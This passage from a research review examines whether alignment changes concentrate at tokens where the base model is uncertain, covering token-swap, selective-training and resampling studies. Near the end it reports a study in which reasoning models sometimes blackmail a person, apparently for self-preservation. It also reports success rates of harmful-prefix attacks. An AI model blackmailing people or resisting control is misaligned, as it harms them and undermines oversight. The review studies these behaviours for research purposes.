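A fair test would give both rules the same number of swaps, with the same second model supplying the tokens. The comparison by Akgül and colleagues comes close, but the oracle swapped at most 4.1% of tokens and the entropy gate up to 8.3%. These percentages also aren't directly comparable, because every oracle swap changes a token, while many of the gate's swaps change nothing where the models already agree.

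*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* compares the two signals on a different task, predicting which of the base model's answers are wrong. It scores each response by averaging the 100 highest values of either the base model's entropy or its cross-entropy with the larger reasoning model. It then measures how often a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

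| Signal | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's entropy | 0.718 | 0.817 |
| Cross-entropy between the models | 0.773 | 0.851 |

Entropy, which uses only the base model, did almost as well, so the second model added only modest information. But predicting that an answer will be wrong is easier than finding the token to change. A response to a hard problem may have high entropy throughout, including at many positions where a swap would have no effect.

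The most useful addition would be a third rule that swaps tokens only where the models disagree and the base model is confident. If those swaps recovered little, uncertainty would be a good way to find the changes that matter for reasoning. If they recovered a lot, the success of entropy gates would show only that different sets of swaps can lead to the same answer.

### Newer methods that act on uncertainty

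Some newer methods use uncertainty to guide generation without taking tokens from an aligned model. To improve reasoning, *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to guide power sampling, which favours responses that already have high probability under the base model.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* replaces the small aligned model with a reward model. When entropy exceeds a threshold, the method picks a word to insert using the reward model's gradient, which estimates how changing a token would change the reward. The language model then generates text up to the next uncertain position. The method repeats this a few times and keeps the version with the highest reward.

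The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 94.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 44.1% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic subjects. For attacks that start the response with harmful text, it reduced the success rate from 54.0% to 26.2%. Since this model is already aligned, the entropy here is $H_A$, not $H_B$. The results show that an assistant's uncertain positions are useful places to intervene, but they don't show that alignment training changed the model's behaviour at those positions.

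The study also tested how often the method needs to intervene, using 100 harmful prompts.

| Entropy threshold (aligned model) | Inserted tokens | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 13.8% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

Lowering the threshold below 1.5 nats added many insertions but stopped at most one more attack, while raising it to 2.0 nats let 12 more attacks succeed. Insertions at positions with uncertainty between 1.5 and 2.0 nats therefore seem to have mattered most. However, the positions are not independent, because each insertion changes the text that follows, which affects where the next uncertain position falls.

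The study also tested top-1 probability in place of entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Successful attacks rose from 26% to 32%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 91.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 54.0% to 52.4% on MMLU-Pro. These results favour entropy if the two versions made about the same number of insertions. Otherwise, the number of insertions, rather than their position, could explain some of the difference.

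## Experiments that train on only the uncertain or only the confident tokens

Token swaps test finished models, but researchers can also intervene during training. They keep the data and method fixed, compute the loss on only some tokens, and measure how much of the usual improvement remains. If alignment works mainly through uncertain positions, training on only those should keep most of the improvement, while training on only the confident ones should lose most of it.

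Most results in both preference training and RLVR fit this prediction. However, in one direct comparison, training on a random fifth of the tokens worked about as well as training on the most uncertain fifth. Training on confident tokens can also help when the training signal shows which token the model should have produced instead.

### Preference training on low-confidence tokens

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, started from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO's reward for a response is the average log-probability of its tokens, and training raises the reward of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sets of tokens that count in the chosen and rejected responses, and let $p(y_t)$ be the model's probability for token $y_t$ given everything before it. The loss is

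$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|S_w|}\sum_{t\in S_w}\log p(y^w_t)-\frac{\beta}{|S_l|}\sum_{t\in S_l}\log p(y^l_t)-\gamma\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ scales the rewards and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should win.

SimPO trains on every token in a response, whereas ConfPO trains only on those whose probability is no higher than the response's average and keeps the rest as context. In a response that sorts some numbers, for example, ConfPO may select the first digit of "22" but not the second, which is easy to predict from the first. The probabilities come from the model being trained, so the selection changes as it learns. ConfPO used about 40% of the tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% by the end.

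Yoon and colleagues compared training on all tokens, only low-confidence tokens and only high-confidence tokens. All three models learned to give the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one in most training pairs. On new questions, however, the model trained on high-confidence tokens hardly improved or got worse, while the one trained on low-confidence tokens did better than the one trained on all tokens. A likely reason is that a model can create a reward gap between two long responses by making small adjustments to many predictable tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.96 to 0.99 increases the reward but barely changes what the model writes.

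The main results use AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares each model's answers to 805 questions with a fixed opponent's answers. The table gives the length-corrected win rate, with the raw win rate in brackets. The "Base" models had already been through SFT.

| Starting model | Before preference training | All tokens (SimPO) | Random tokens | Low-confidence tokens (ConfPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
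| Mistral-7B Base | 4.8 (2.9) | 27.1 (23.4) | 23.3 (21.4) | 28.9 (26.7) |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 6.9 (3.8) | 27.0 (25.7) | 24.0 (22.8) | 28.3 (32.7) |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.4 (18.8) | 37.0 (37.3) | – | 39.1 (38.4) |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 33.1 (32.2) | 48.8 (44.4) | – | 49.1 (45.0) |

ConfPO's advantage over SimPO is small. It is 0.3 to 2.1 points after the length correction, and each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The largest raw gain, 7 points for Llama-3-8B Base, came with responses about 50% longer and fell to 1.3 points after the correction. The random control is more informative, because both models did worse with the same share of tokens chosen at random than with all tokens. ConfPO's result therefore depends on which tokens it keeps. The method also improved DPO by 4 to 5 points.

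The selected tokens were spread almost evenly over the length of the responses, so the gain doesn't come simply from training on openings.

ConfPO selects tokens by the probability the model assigns to the token in the data, not by entropy. A token that contradicts a confident prediction, such as B at the confident position in the four-token example, therefore counts as low-confidence, and the high-confidence condition consists of tokens the model already favoured. The experiment shows that there is little to gain from training a model on what it already predicts, but not that overturning confident predictions is useless.

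### Choosing tokens with a second model

*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) selects tokens for DPO by comparing the model in training with a reference model. In a chosen response, a token scores highly if the reference model gives it a higher log-probability than the model in training does. In a rejected response, it scores highly if the reference model gives it a lower one. Training uses the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The scores depend on disagreement between the two models, so the method can select a position where the model in training is confident, provided that the reference model disagrees.

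Dong tested anonymised models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

| Method | Reference or teacher | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all tokens | The SFT model | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| Selective DPO | Same size | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Distillation with preferences | Much larger | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| Selective DPO | Much larger | 22.5% | 26.9% |

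Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO by little more than a point when the reference model was the same size as the model being trained. Using a much larger reference model added another 8 or 9 points. Distillation from the same larger model recovered most of the improvement, so most of it probably comes from the larger model's knowledge. Selecting tokens by the trained model's own confidence takes less compute, but it can't draw on that knowledge.

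### Reinforcement learning on the most uncertain fifth

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* applied the same idea to RLVR. It trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with DAPO, but updated them using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table compares this with ordinary DAPO.

| Base model | Six-benchmark average, all tokens | Six-benchmark average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
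|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens worked as well as training on all tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, and better for the larger models. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on programming problems, although it had trained only on mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model did markedly worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens, even though this group is four times as large.

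The study attributes the gain to exploration, because the model kept more variety in its reasoning and wrote longer responses when the confident tokens were left out of training. The evidence from models outside the Qwen family is limited. Llama-3.1-8B could solve only about 1% of the training problems, so it first needed supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, and its scores stayed low enough that the researchers found the result less convincing.

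This experiment uses the entropy of the model being trained, which is a fair substitute for $H_B$. After 1,360 steps, the most uncertain fifth of positions under the trained 14-billion-parameter model still overlapped by 87% with the most uncertain fifth under its base model.

### A random fifth does almost as well

A random sample of tokens gives an unbiased, if noisier, estimate of the full gradient, so matching full training with a fifth of the tokens does not prove that the rest are useless. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained a Qwen3-8B base model on a random 20% of tokens and reached 97.8% of the score of full training.

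In a separate comparison they added a version trained on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

| Tokens used | Average of four benchmarks | AIME | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 5.8 | 71.8 |
| Random 20% | 33.7 | 8.1 | 70.9 |
| Most uncertain 20% | 34.4 | 1.8 | 74.4 |

The averages are too close to tell apart. On AIME, the hardest of these tests, training on only the uncertain tokens gave the worst results, whereas the earlier study found its largest gains on such problems. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because the earlier one also found almost no advantage at 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues did not repeat its larger runs in this comparison. Their models also scored far lower on AIME than the earlier study's, so an advantage that appears late in training might not have had time to develop.

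A random fifth of the tokens also contains about a fifth of the uncertain ones, or 4% of the whole text. The bottom 80%, which failed, contains none. Both results would make sense if RLVR needs some uncertain tokens but not all of them. The decline with the bottom 80% is therefore better evidence that uncertainty matters than the success of the top 20% is.

Li and colleagues' main finding concerns attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. Training on tokens with high attention entropy collapsed in five of eight runs. We can infer little from this about uncertain predictions, because attention entropy is only weakly correlated with the entropy of the model's predictions ($r=-0.19$).

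Other recent methods rely less on entropy alone. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) combines entropy with the probability of the sampled token, because emphasizing improbable tokens too much can make training unstable. *GMTS* (2026) selects tokens by the size of their gradients.

### Training at uncertain positions and holding the rest still

In the experiments so far, the model's predictions for tokens left out of the loss were free to change. ReasonMaxxer, a method from Akgül and colleagues, adds a penalty to discourage such changes.

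1. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 mathematics problems.
2. The method keeps 50 problems on which some solutions are right and some wrong.
3. It marks each position where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold, usually a few percent of the text.
4. At marked positions, training makes the tokens from correct solutions more probable and those from wrong solutions less probable. At all other positions, it penalises any divergence from the base model.

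If $D$ is the set of marked positions, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $A$ the advantage of the solution, calculated as in GRPO, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t\in D}A\,\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x_t)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{t\notin D}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_B(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)$$

The threshold applies to $H_B$ on text that the base model wrote, so anyone with only the base model could find the same positions. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

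| Base model | Before training | GRPO (SimpleRL) | PPO | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 | 24.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 41.0 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 40.9 | 43.6 | 44.0 |

Akgül and colleagues put the cost of each ReasonMaxxer run at $4 to $25, compared with $200 to $103,000 for the reinforcement learning runs in the table. Results for the smallest model held up across thresholds from 1.0 to 2.2 nats. The best scores came at 1.4 nats, which marked 5.2% of tokens. The full method, which also learns from incorrect solutions, raised this model's score on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 50.2%. Training on only the correct solutions raised it to 39.8%.

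This is the best evidence that changes at uncertain positions are enough to improve mathematics performance this much. It isn't conclusive, because the penalty discourages changes elsewhere without ruling them out. Fifty problems are also too few to teach much mathematics, so part of the gain may come from getting the base model to answer in a suitable form, as with nudging. The reverse experiment, training at confident positions while discouraging changes at uncertain ones, would show how much of the gain depends on which positions are trained.

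### When confident tokens are worth training

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from confident positions in RLVR. Suppose one learns whether a response ended in a correct answer, and asks how much this changes the probabilities of the token at some earlier position. The average change is the mutual information between the token and the outcome $R$, which cannot exceed the entropy at that position:

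$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,R)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]\le H(x)$$

At the confident position in the four-token example, the change averaged over all outcomes is at most 0.21 nats. But if only 2% of responses succeed, as when the model makes a confident mistake on a hard problem, the change among the successful ones could be many times larger.

These mistakes are easier to see in distillation. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes a response and a larger "teacher" model provides its own next-token distribution at every position. Training on half the tokens, chosen with a preference for high entropy, matched or beat training on all of them in most tests. But training on fewer than 10% of the tokens, only those where the student was confident and the teacher strongly disagreed, came close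 to full training. On a planning benchmark, training on 20% of tokens from this group beat full training.

This result is compatible with the failure of RLVR when it trains on only the confident tokens, because a teacher can supply the correct token even when the student didn't write it, whereas RLVR can reward only tokens that the model produces. SFT and preference data can also supply correct tokens that the model didn't write.

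Xu and colleagues also prove that a selection score based only on entropy gives almost no weight to these tokens. Entropy is low for both confident mistakes and confident correct predictions, so finding the mistakes takes a second model.

Some RLVR methods keep confident tokens but treat them differently from uncertain ones. *HTPO* (Yao, Li et al., 2026) divides tokens into eight groups by the difficulty of the problem, the correctness of the answer and the entropy of the position. On hard problems with correct answers, it drops only some of the most confident tokens. HTPO beat DAPO by 8.6 points on AIME 2024, but it changes several parts of the objective at once, so the gain can't be attributed to how it treats confident tokens. In *Entropy-Gated Selective Policy Optimization* (2026), performance fell by 4.8% when training reinforced confident tokens regardless of whether the answer was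 right, apparently because the model became more confident in its mistakes.

### A method that leaves the uncertain tokens out

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the studies that favour uncertain tokens. Its method, EKSFT, removes two overlapping groups of tokens from the SFT loss: the 20% with the highest entropy and the 20% where the model has moved furthest from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. At these positions, the model is not trained to imitate the given answer. Extra terms in the loss encourage it to stay uncertain and close to the starting model.

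The purpose is to preserve variety before reinforcement learning begins. Liu and colleagues ran SFT for eight passes over only 3,000 worked solutions. Each solution shows just one next step, even where several would be reasonable, and repeated imitation teaches the model to drop the others. The model then has fewer alternatives to try during reinforcement learning. The table gives the average share of competition problems solved on a single attempt, followed by the share solved at least once in 32 attempts.

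| Model and stage | Ordinary SFT | EKSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, after SFT | 41.0 / 63.3 | 41.7 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, after DAPO | 45.8 / 70.2 | 47.4 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, after SFT | 39.1 / 70.4 | 43.1 / 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, after DAPO | 48.3 / 72.7 | 51.1 / 78.3 |

Masking without the extra terms lowered the smaller model's single-attempt average to 39.4, below ordinary SFT, but the larger model's average of 41.3 was still above ordinary SFT. Liu and colleagues also tried removing a random 10% of tokens, which did much worse than EKSFT. That control is hard to interpret because it also encouraged uncertainty at the removed positions, most of which would have been confident positions, where uncertainty does damage.

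EKSFT and the 80/20 study agree that training has a strong effect at uncertain positions. They differ on whether that effect is desirable, which depends on the data. RLVR compares several of the model's own attempts and reinforces the choices that worked, while SFT on a small dataset reinforces whichever choice the dataset's author made.

The overlap between the two masked groups is also relevant to the first claim, that changes fall mostly at uncertain positions. On average, the overlap was half the size of the groups' union. Since each group holds 20% of the tokens, about two thirds of the most changed tokens were also among the most uncertain, compared with 20% by chance. This is only indirect evidence about $H_B$, because the entropy comes from the partly trained model and the extra terms affect both measures.

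### Where training helps and where the model changes

A useful training signal at a position doesn't mean that the finished model differs from its base model there. All positions share the same weights, so an update from one token alters predictions at others. Liu and colleagues observed that predictions for tokens they had removed from the loss still became less uncertain and moved away from those of the starting model, which is why they added the extra terms. A model trained only on uncertain tokens could end up with changed predictions at confident positions too. Checking this would require comparing the selectively trained model with its base model token by token.

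In ConfPO, training on only the confident tokens raised the training reward but not the quality of the answers, so a model can respond to training on tokens that make little difference to its behaviour.

The benchmarks also limit the conclusions. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard mostly reward helpful answers, and the mathematics tests reward correct ones. A model that had lost its ability to refuse harmful requests could score just as well on the mathematics tests. To test safety, researchers could use preference pairs in which the chosen response refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. They would sort the tokens by the base model's entropy, rather than by the probability of the given token, and train separate models on the uncertain and confident groups. If the model trained on uncertain tokens refused as reliably as one trained on all tokens, uncertain positions would be enough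 to teach refusal too.

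## Whether uncertain tokens mark choices about values or only about wording

The third claim is that the changes important for values occur at uncertain positions. Testing it requires measuring how each token affects the response. Such measures exist, but in reasoning tasks they match entropy only loosely. On moral and political questions, researchers have measured how training changes a model's answers, but not how uncertain the base model was at the tokens responsible for those changes.

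### Testing whether a token changes the outcome

A position is value-relevant if the choice of token there changes what the response recommends, permits, refuses or asserts about right and wrong. The token alone is a poor guide to this, because "should" often appears in advice about train tickets and "but" can reverse a moral judgement. The way to test a position is to continue the response from each candidate token and compare the results.

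1. Fix the text up to the position and choose some candidate tokens. To study alignment, include the top choices of both the base model and the aligned model.
2. Force one candidate as the next token and sample many continuations.
3. Sort the continuations by outcome, such as whether they refuse a request or which side of a dispute they support.
4. Repeat with the other candidates and compare the outcomes.

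The same model should write all the continuations, so that any difference comes from the forced token. Using more continuations reduces sampling error. For an outcome that occurs about half the time, 30 continuations per token give a standard error of about 13 percentage points on the difference between two tokens, and 100 give about 7 points.

Suppose a base model reaches the two positions below.

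| Token probabilities | Token entropy | Chance of refusal after each token | Information about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four synonyms, 0.25 each | 1.39 | The same for all four | 0 |
| "cannot" 0.95, "can" 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.99 after "cannot", 0.02 after "can" | 0.16 |

The last column is the mutual information between the token $T$ and the outcome $O$, which is the average amount by which learning the token reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

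$$I(T;O)=H(O)-H(O\mid T)$$

At the second position, the chance of refusal before the token is $0.95\times0.99+0.05\times0.02\approx0.94$, which gives an outcome entropy of 0.22 nats. Knowing the token reduces this to 0.06 nats on average, so the token provides about 0.16 nats of information about whether the model refuses. At the first position, knowing the token doesn't change the uncertainty about the outcome. A token entropy threshold of 1 nat would flag the first position and skip the second.

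The bound from the theory of RLVR, on what a token can reveal about a correct answer, holds for any outcome. Mutual information also equals the token's entropy minus whatever uncertainty about the token remains once the outcome is known, so

$$I(T;O)\le H(T)$$

A token can carry a lot of information about the outcome only if the model was uncertain at that position, and even then it may carry none.

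This limits how much a model's own sampling affects the outcome at a confident position, because the model nearly always draws the same token. The other token can still have a large effect when it is drawn. Suppose alignment swaps the two probabilities, so that "can" rises from 0.05 to 0.95, and the continuations after each token stay the same. The chance of refusal then falls from 94% to 7%. Most responses have changed, but the entropy is 0.20 nats in both models, and the token carries only about 0.15 nats of information about the outcome in the aligned one. In the base model alone, this information is therefore no better than entropy for finding such a change.

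### Why high entropy favours choices of wording

Many value choices are between two options, such as "can" and "cannot" or "yes" and "no". The entropy of a two-way choice is at most 0.69 nats, whereas the entropy of a choice among many synonyms can be much higher. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, the most uncertain fifth of tokens had an entropy above 0.672 nats. A two-way choice exceeds that threshold only if the likelier option has a probability of about 60% or less.

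Real positions usually have more than two plausible tokens. A model that might either refuse or comply may also have several ways to begin a refusal, which raises the entropy. This extra entropy comes from the wording of the refusal and would be there even if the model were certain to refuse.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the tokens that set out a plan in models' reasoning with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens were in the high-entropy group, but they made up less than 10% of it. Many of the others were variations in phrasing or calculation that didn't change the line of reasoning. If value choices follow the same pattern, an entropy threshold would find most of them, but they would be a small share of the tokens it selected, and many of the rest would be choices of wording.

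*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) tested whether uncertain tokens affect the answer. The models, all trained from Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether two numbers in company reports referred to the same fact. For each response, the method took the five positions with the highest entropy, substituted each of the three most likely alternatives, and sampled ten continuations. It counted a position as a fork if any substitute changed the final answer in more than half of its continuations. This check is meant to exclude cases where the model is uncertain between words with almost the same meaning, such as "company" and "company's". The paper illustrates such cases with a case study but doesn't report how often they occur.

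In the model that had learned from human explanations before RLVR, the forks that passed included "different", "not" and "no". In two models trained by other methods, they were mostly connectives such as "but", "if" and "because", which Lin and colleagues described as mostly stylistic. In these reasoning tasks, at least some of them decided the answer, so a list of the changed words can't show whether alignment changed only the wording. The method examined only the most uncertain positions, so it would have missed any confident prediction that mattered.

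Intervening at uncertain positions can also improve a model's answers. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that intervenes when a token's entropy is more than four standard deviations above the mean of the previous 25 tokens. The method adjusts the model's internal state to make the next prediction more certain while staying consistent with the text so far. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024 from 49.3% to 61.3%. Some of the flagged positions must therefore have affected the answers, but a mathematics score can't show whether similar spikes occur at choices about values.

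Low entropy doesn't mean that a choice is important either. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" every time, with an entropy below 0.001 bits, although a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. This shows that a model can be almost certain about an arbitrary choice, though the result concerns $H_A$ because both models are aligned.

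### What resampling shows about confident positions

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough token-by-token test so far. They took GPT-3.5's responses to 30 prompts from each of seven tasks, including mathematics, general knowledge and story writing. At every position in a response, they sampled 30 continuations from each token that had a probability of at least 5%, and used a second model to extract the final answers. They then looked for points where the distribution of answers changed abruptly.

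They found at least one such point in 63% of the responses to a letter puzzle, 43% of those to academic questions and 27% of those to school mathematics problems. In one physics answer, the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and the choice determined its answer. Other such points looked like choices of style. In one mathematics problem, an opening bracket led most often to the answer $3,528, while "by" led most often to $504, and both answers were wrong.

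Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether forks were simply improbable tokens. They found almost no correlation, and a slightly positive one, between a token's probability and the likelihood of an abrupt change there. Many of the most likely change points were at tokens the model had given a high probability. This suggests that confident positions often decide the answer, but there is a simple arithmetical reason to doubt it.

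Let $p$ be the probability of the chosen token. The distribution of answers before the token is an average over all possible tokens, and the chosen one already has weight $p$ in it. Choosing that token therefore can't change the probability of any answer by more than $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.99, the limit is one percentage point, so any large jump measured at a nearly certain token must come from errors in estimating the distributions or locating the change. Bigelow and colleagues report that their detection model initially produced many false positives in responses where little changed. *Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up to their work, warns that with few samples it is hard to tell real changes from noise, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

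A second analysis by Bigelow and colleagues gives better evidence that confident positions matter. They estimated the chance that a model completes a response without drawing a token that would greatly change the distribution of answers. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Many of the tokens that could have changed the answer were individually unlikely, but the risk accumulated over the whole response. For example, if each of 30 positions has a 5% chance of producing such a token, the response has only a 21% chance of avoiding them all. A position with a single alternative at 5% probability has an entropy of 0.20 nats, so an entropy threshold would probably miss all 30.

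The 5% minimum also excludes every position where the top token has a probability above 95%, because no alternative can reach 5%. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the effect of choosing a different token where the model is most confident, which is where it would be most useful to know.

*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) measured how removing particular tokens changed the performance of small models that had learned from a larger teacher, and compared this effect directly with entropy. On MATH-500, the effect had almost no correlation with the small model's entropy, the teacher's entropy or the remaining KL divergence between the two (every coefficient was below 0.07 in absolute value). The most important tokens were spread across the whole range of entropy.

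This is evidence against using entropy to find important tokens, but two features of the study's design could have weakened the correlation. The study gave each word in the vocabulary a single score instead of scoring each position, so if a word mattered only where the model was uncertain, its score would have mixed those positions with the rest. The study also selected words on which the small model still differed from its teacher, which narrowed the range of divergence.

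In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead of tokens. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect response to each. For each sentence, they compared the answers from 100 continuations that kept it with the answers from continuations where the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning instead. Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences in which it recalled facts or did calculations. In one response, the model was heading for a wrong answer, but its expected accuracy rose sharply after it wrote a sentence proposing to convert a number to decimal.

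When Bogdan and colleagues resampled the planning and reconsidering sentences, the model often wrote something with a different meaning, whereas it tended to repeat the content of its calculations. So the sentences that mattered most were also those where the model's output was less certain, although the researchers did not set out to compare these effects with token entropy.

Their choice of problems may have favoured this result. They used only problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and ignored sentences written after the answer was practically settled. These criteria would exclude a moral question on which the model gives the same verdict nearly every time, even though alignment might have reversed the base model's verdict.

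### Measuring uncertainty about meaning

Semantic entropy is an attempt to remove wording from the measure of uncertainty. As Toney-Wails and Wails recount, Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and found that it outperformed other uncertainty measures on question answering. One samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If the groups have probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_C$, then

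$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}q_c\log q_c$$

Five samples that say the same thing in different words give zero. Five with different meanings give $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats.

The same calculation works from any point in a response. In the example above, with the groups "refuses" and "complies", the semantic entropy is 0.22 nats just before "cannot" or "can" and averages 0.06 nats just after. The token therefore provides 0.16 nats of information about whether the model refuses. Repeating the calculation at each position would show where the outcome is decided. A single value before a token is not enough, because the outcome may be just as uncertain after it.

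Semantic entropy can't reveal uncertainty that is absent from the tokens. Each sampled text has one meaning, so the entropy over meanings can't exceed the entropy over texts, which is the sum of the expected token entropies. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports a token entropy of 0.000 bits for a small model's answer of "D" to a multiple-choice question, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. These figures can't both describe the same distribution, so the example doesn't show that a model can be certain of every token but unsure of its answer.

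Grouping by meaning also lets the test work on open-ended text and on commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) scored each token by how much it changed the dominant meaning of 20 sampled continuations, with another language model as the judge. The study could not compare these scores with entropy because the service it used didn't supply token probabilities.

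### Moral and political questions

To see what training changes, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the base model through SFT and preference training. Much of the research on models' values can't show this because it compares only finished models' answers with opinion polls. At regular intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. On a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

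SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became barely more neutral, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers usually use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them political views.

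Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training with standard datasets then changes values very little, but their figures vary by method. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18, both larger than the shift towards support for immigration that Alpaca had produced. DPO produced smaller changes, of at most 0.13 on the three topics for which they give figures.

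They attribute the limited effect to the training pairs, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually take the same stance and differ in style. To test this, they made pairs with opposite stances. When the chosen responses supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support for it by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO, which has a KL penalty, left it unchanged. So preference training can change a model's values as well as its style, but how much depends on the data and the algorithm.

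These results concern whole responses, and a change in stance need not come from a single token. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show that an influence can build up gradually. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginnings of these responses into prompts without the hint. The more of a response they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

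Bigelow and colleagues saw gradual shifts more often in story writing, the only one of their seven tasks without a correct answer, than in the other six. If opinions also form gradually, alignment could change a model's stance through many small changes in probability. Few of these changes would count as shifted positions, and forcing one token at a time might show little effect.

Macar and colleagues also applied resampling to moral decisions, including a scenario in which reasoning models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves. They took 20 blackmailing responses from each of four models and resampled from every sentence, repeating the process if the idea they had removed came back later. Removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed how often the models blackmailed the person, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.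 A search for moral vocabulary would therefore have picked out the wrong sentences, because the statements that sounded most like values did not drive the decision.

Another of their experiments shows a problem with forcing tokens. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect when inserted into the reasoning. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had a much larger effect and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A model may ignore or correct text it would not have written. For example, after a forced "can", a base model might continue "understand why you ask, but" and refuse anyway, while the aligned model might comply. Researchers would therefore need to run the test twice, once with each model writing the continuations.

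None of these studies of value-laden prompts compared changes in values with the base model's token entropy. So the claim that such changes fall at uncertain positions is untested for values in the ordinary sense, such as views on immigration or the death penalty. The evidence from mathematics can't show whether it holds there, because a base model's entropy may be high when it works through a hard problem but very low when it gives an opinion in response to a particular question.

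A direct test could use the questions and code that Bhatia and colleagues have released, with their classification of stances as the grouping step. Researchers could run a base model and its SFT version over the same answers, find the positions where their top tokens differ, force each token in turn, and compare the stances of the resulting answers. Sorting the positions by $H_B$ would show whether the tokens that change a stance are more or less uncertain than those that change only the wording.

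The test would take a manageable amount of compute for small models. If the top token changed at 22% of positions, as it did for Llama-2-7B, a 256-token answer would have about 57 positions to test. Generating 100 continuations for each of the two tokens at each position, with an average of 128 tokens left in the answer, would take about 1.5 million tokens per answer for each model that generates the continuations. Bigelow and colleagues used about 1 million per response.

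## Whether refusals and other safety changes occur at confident tokens

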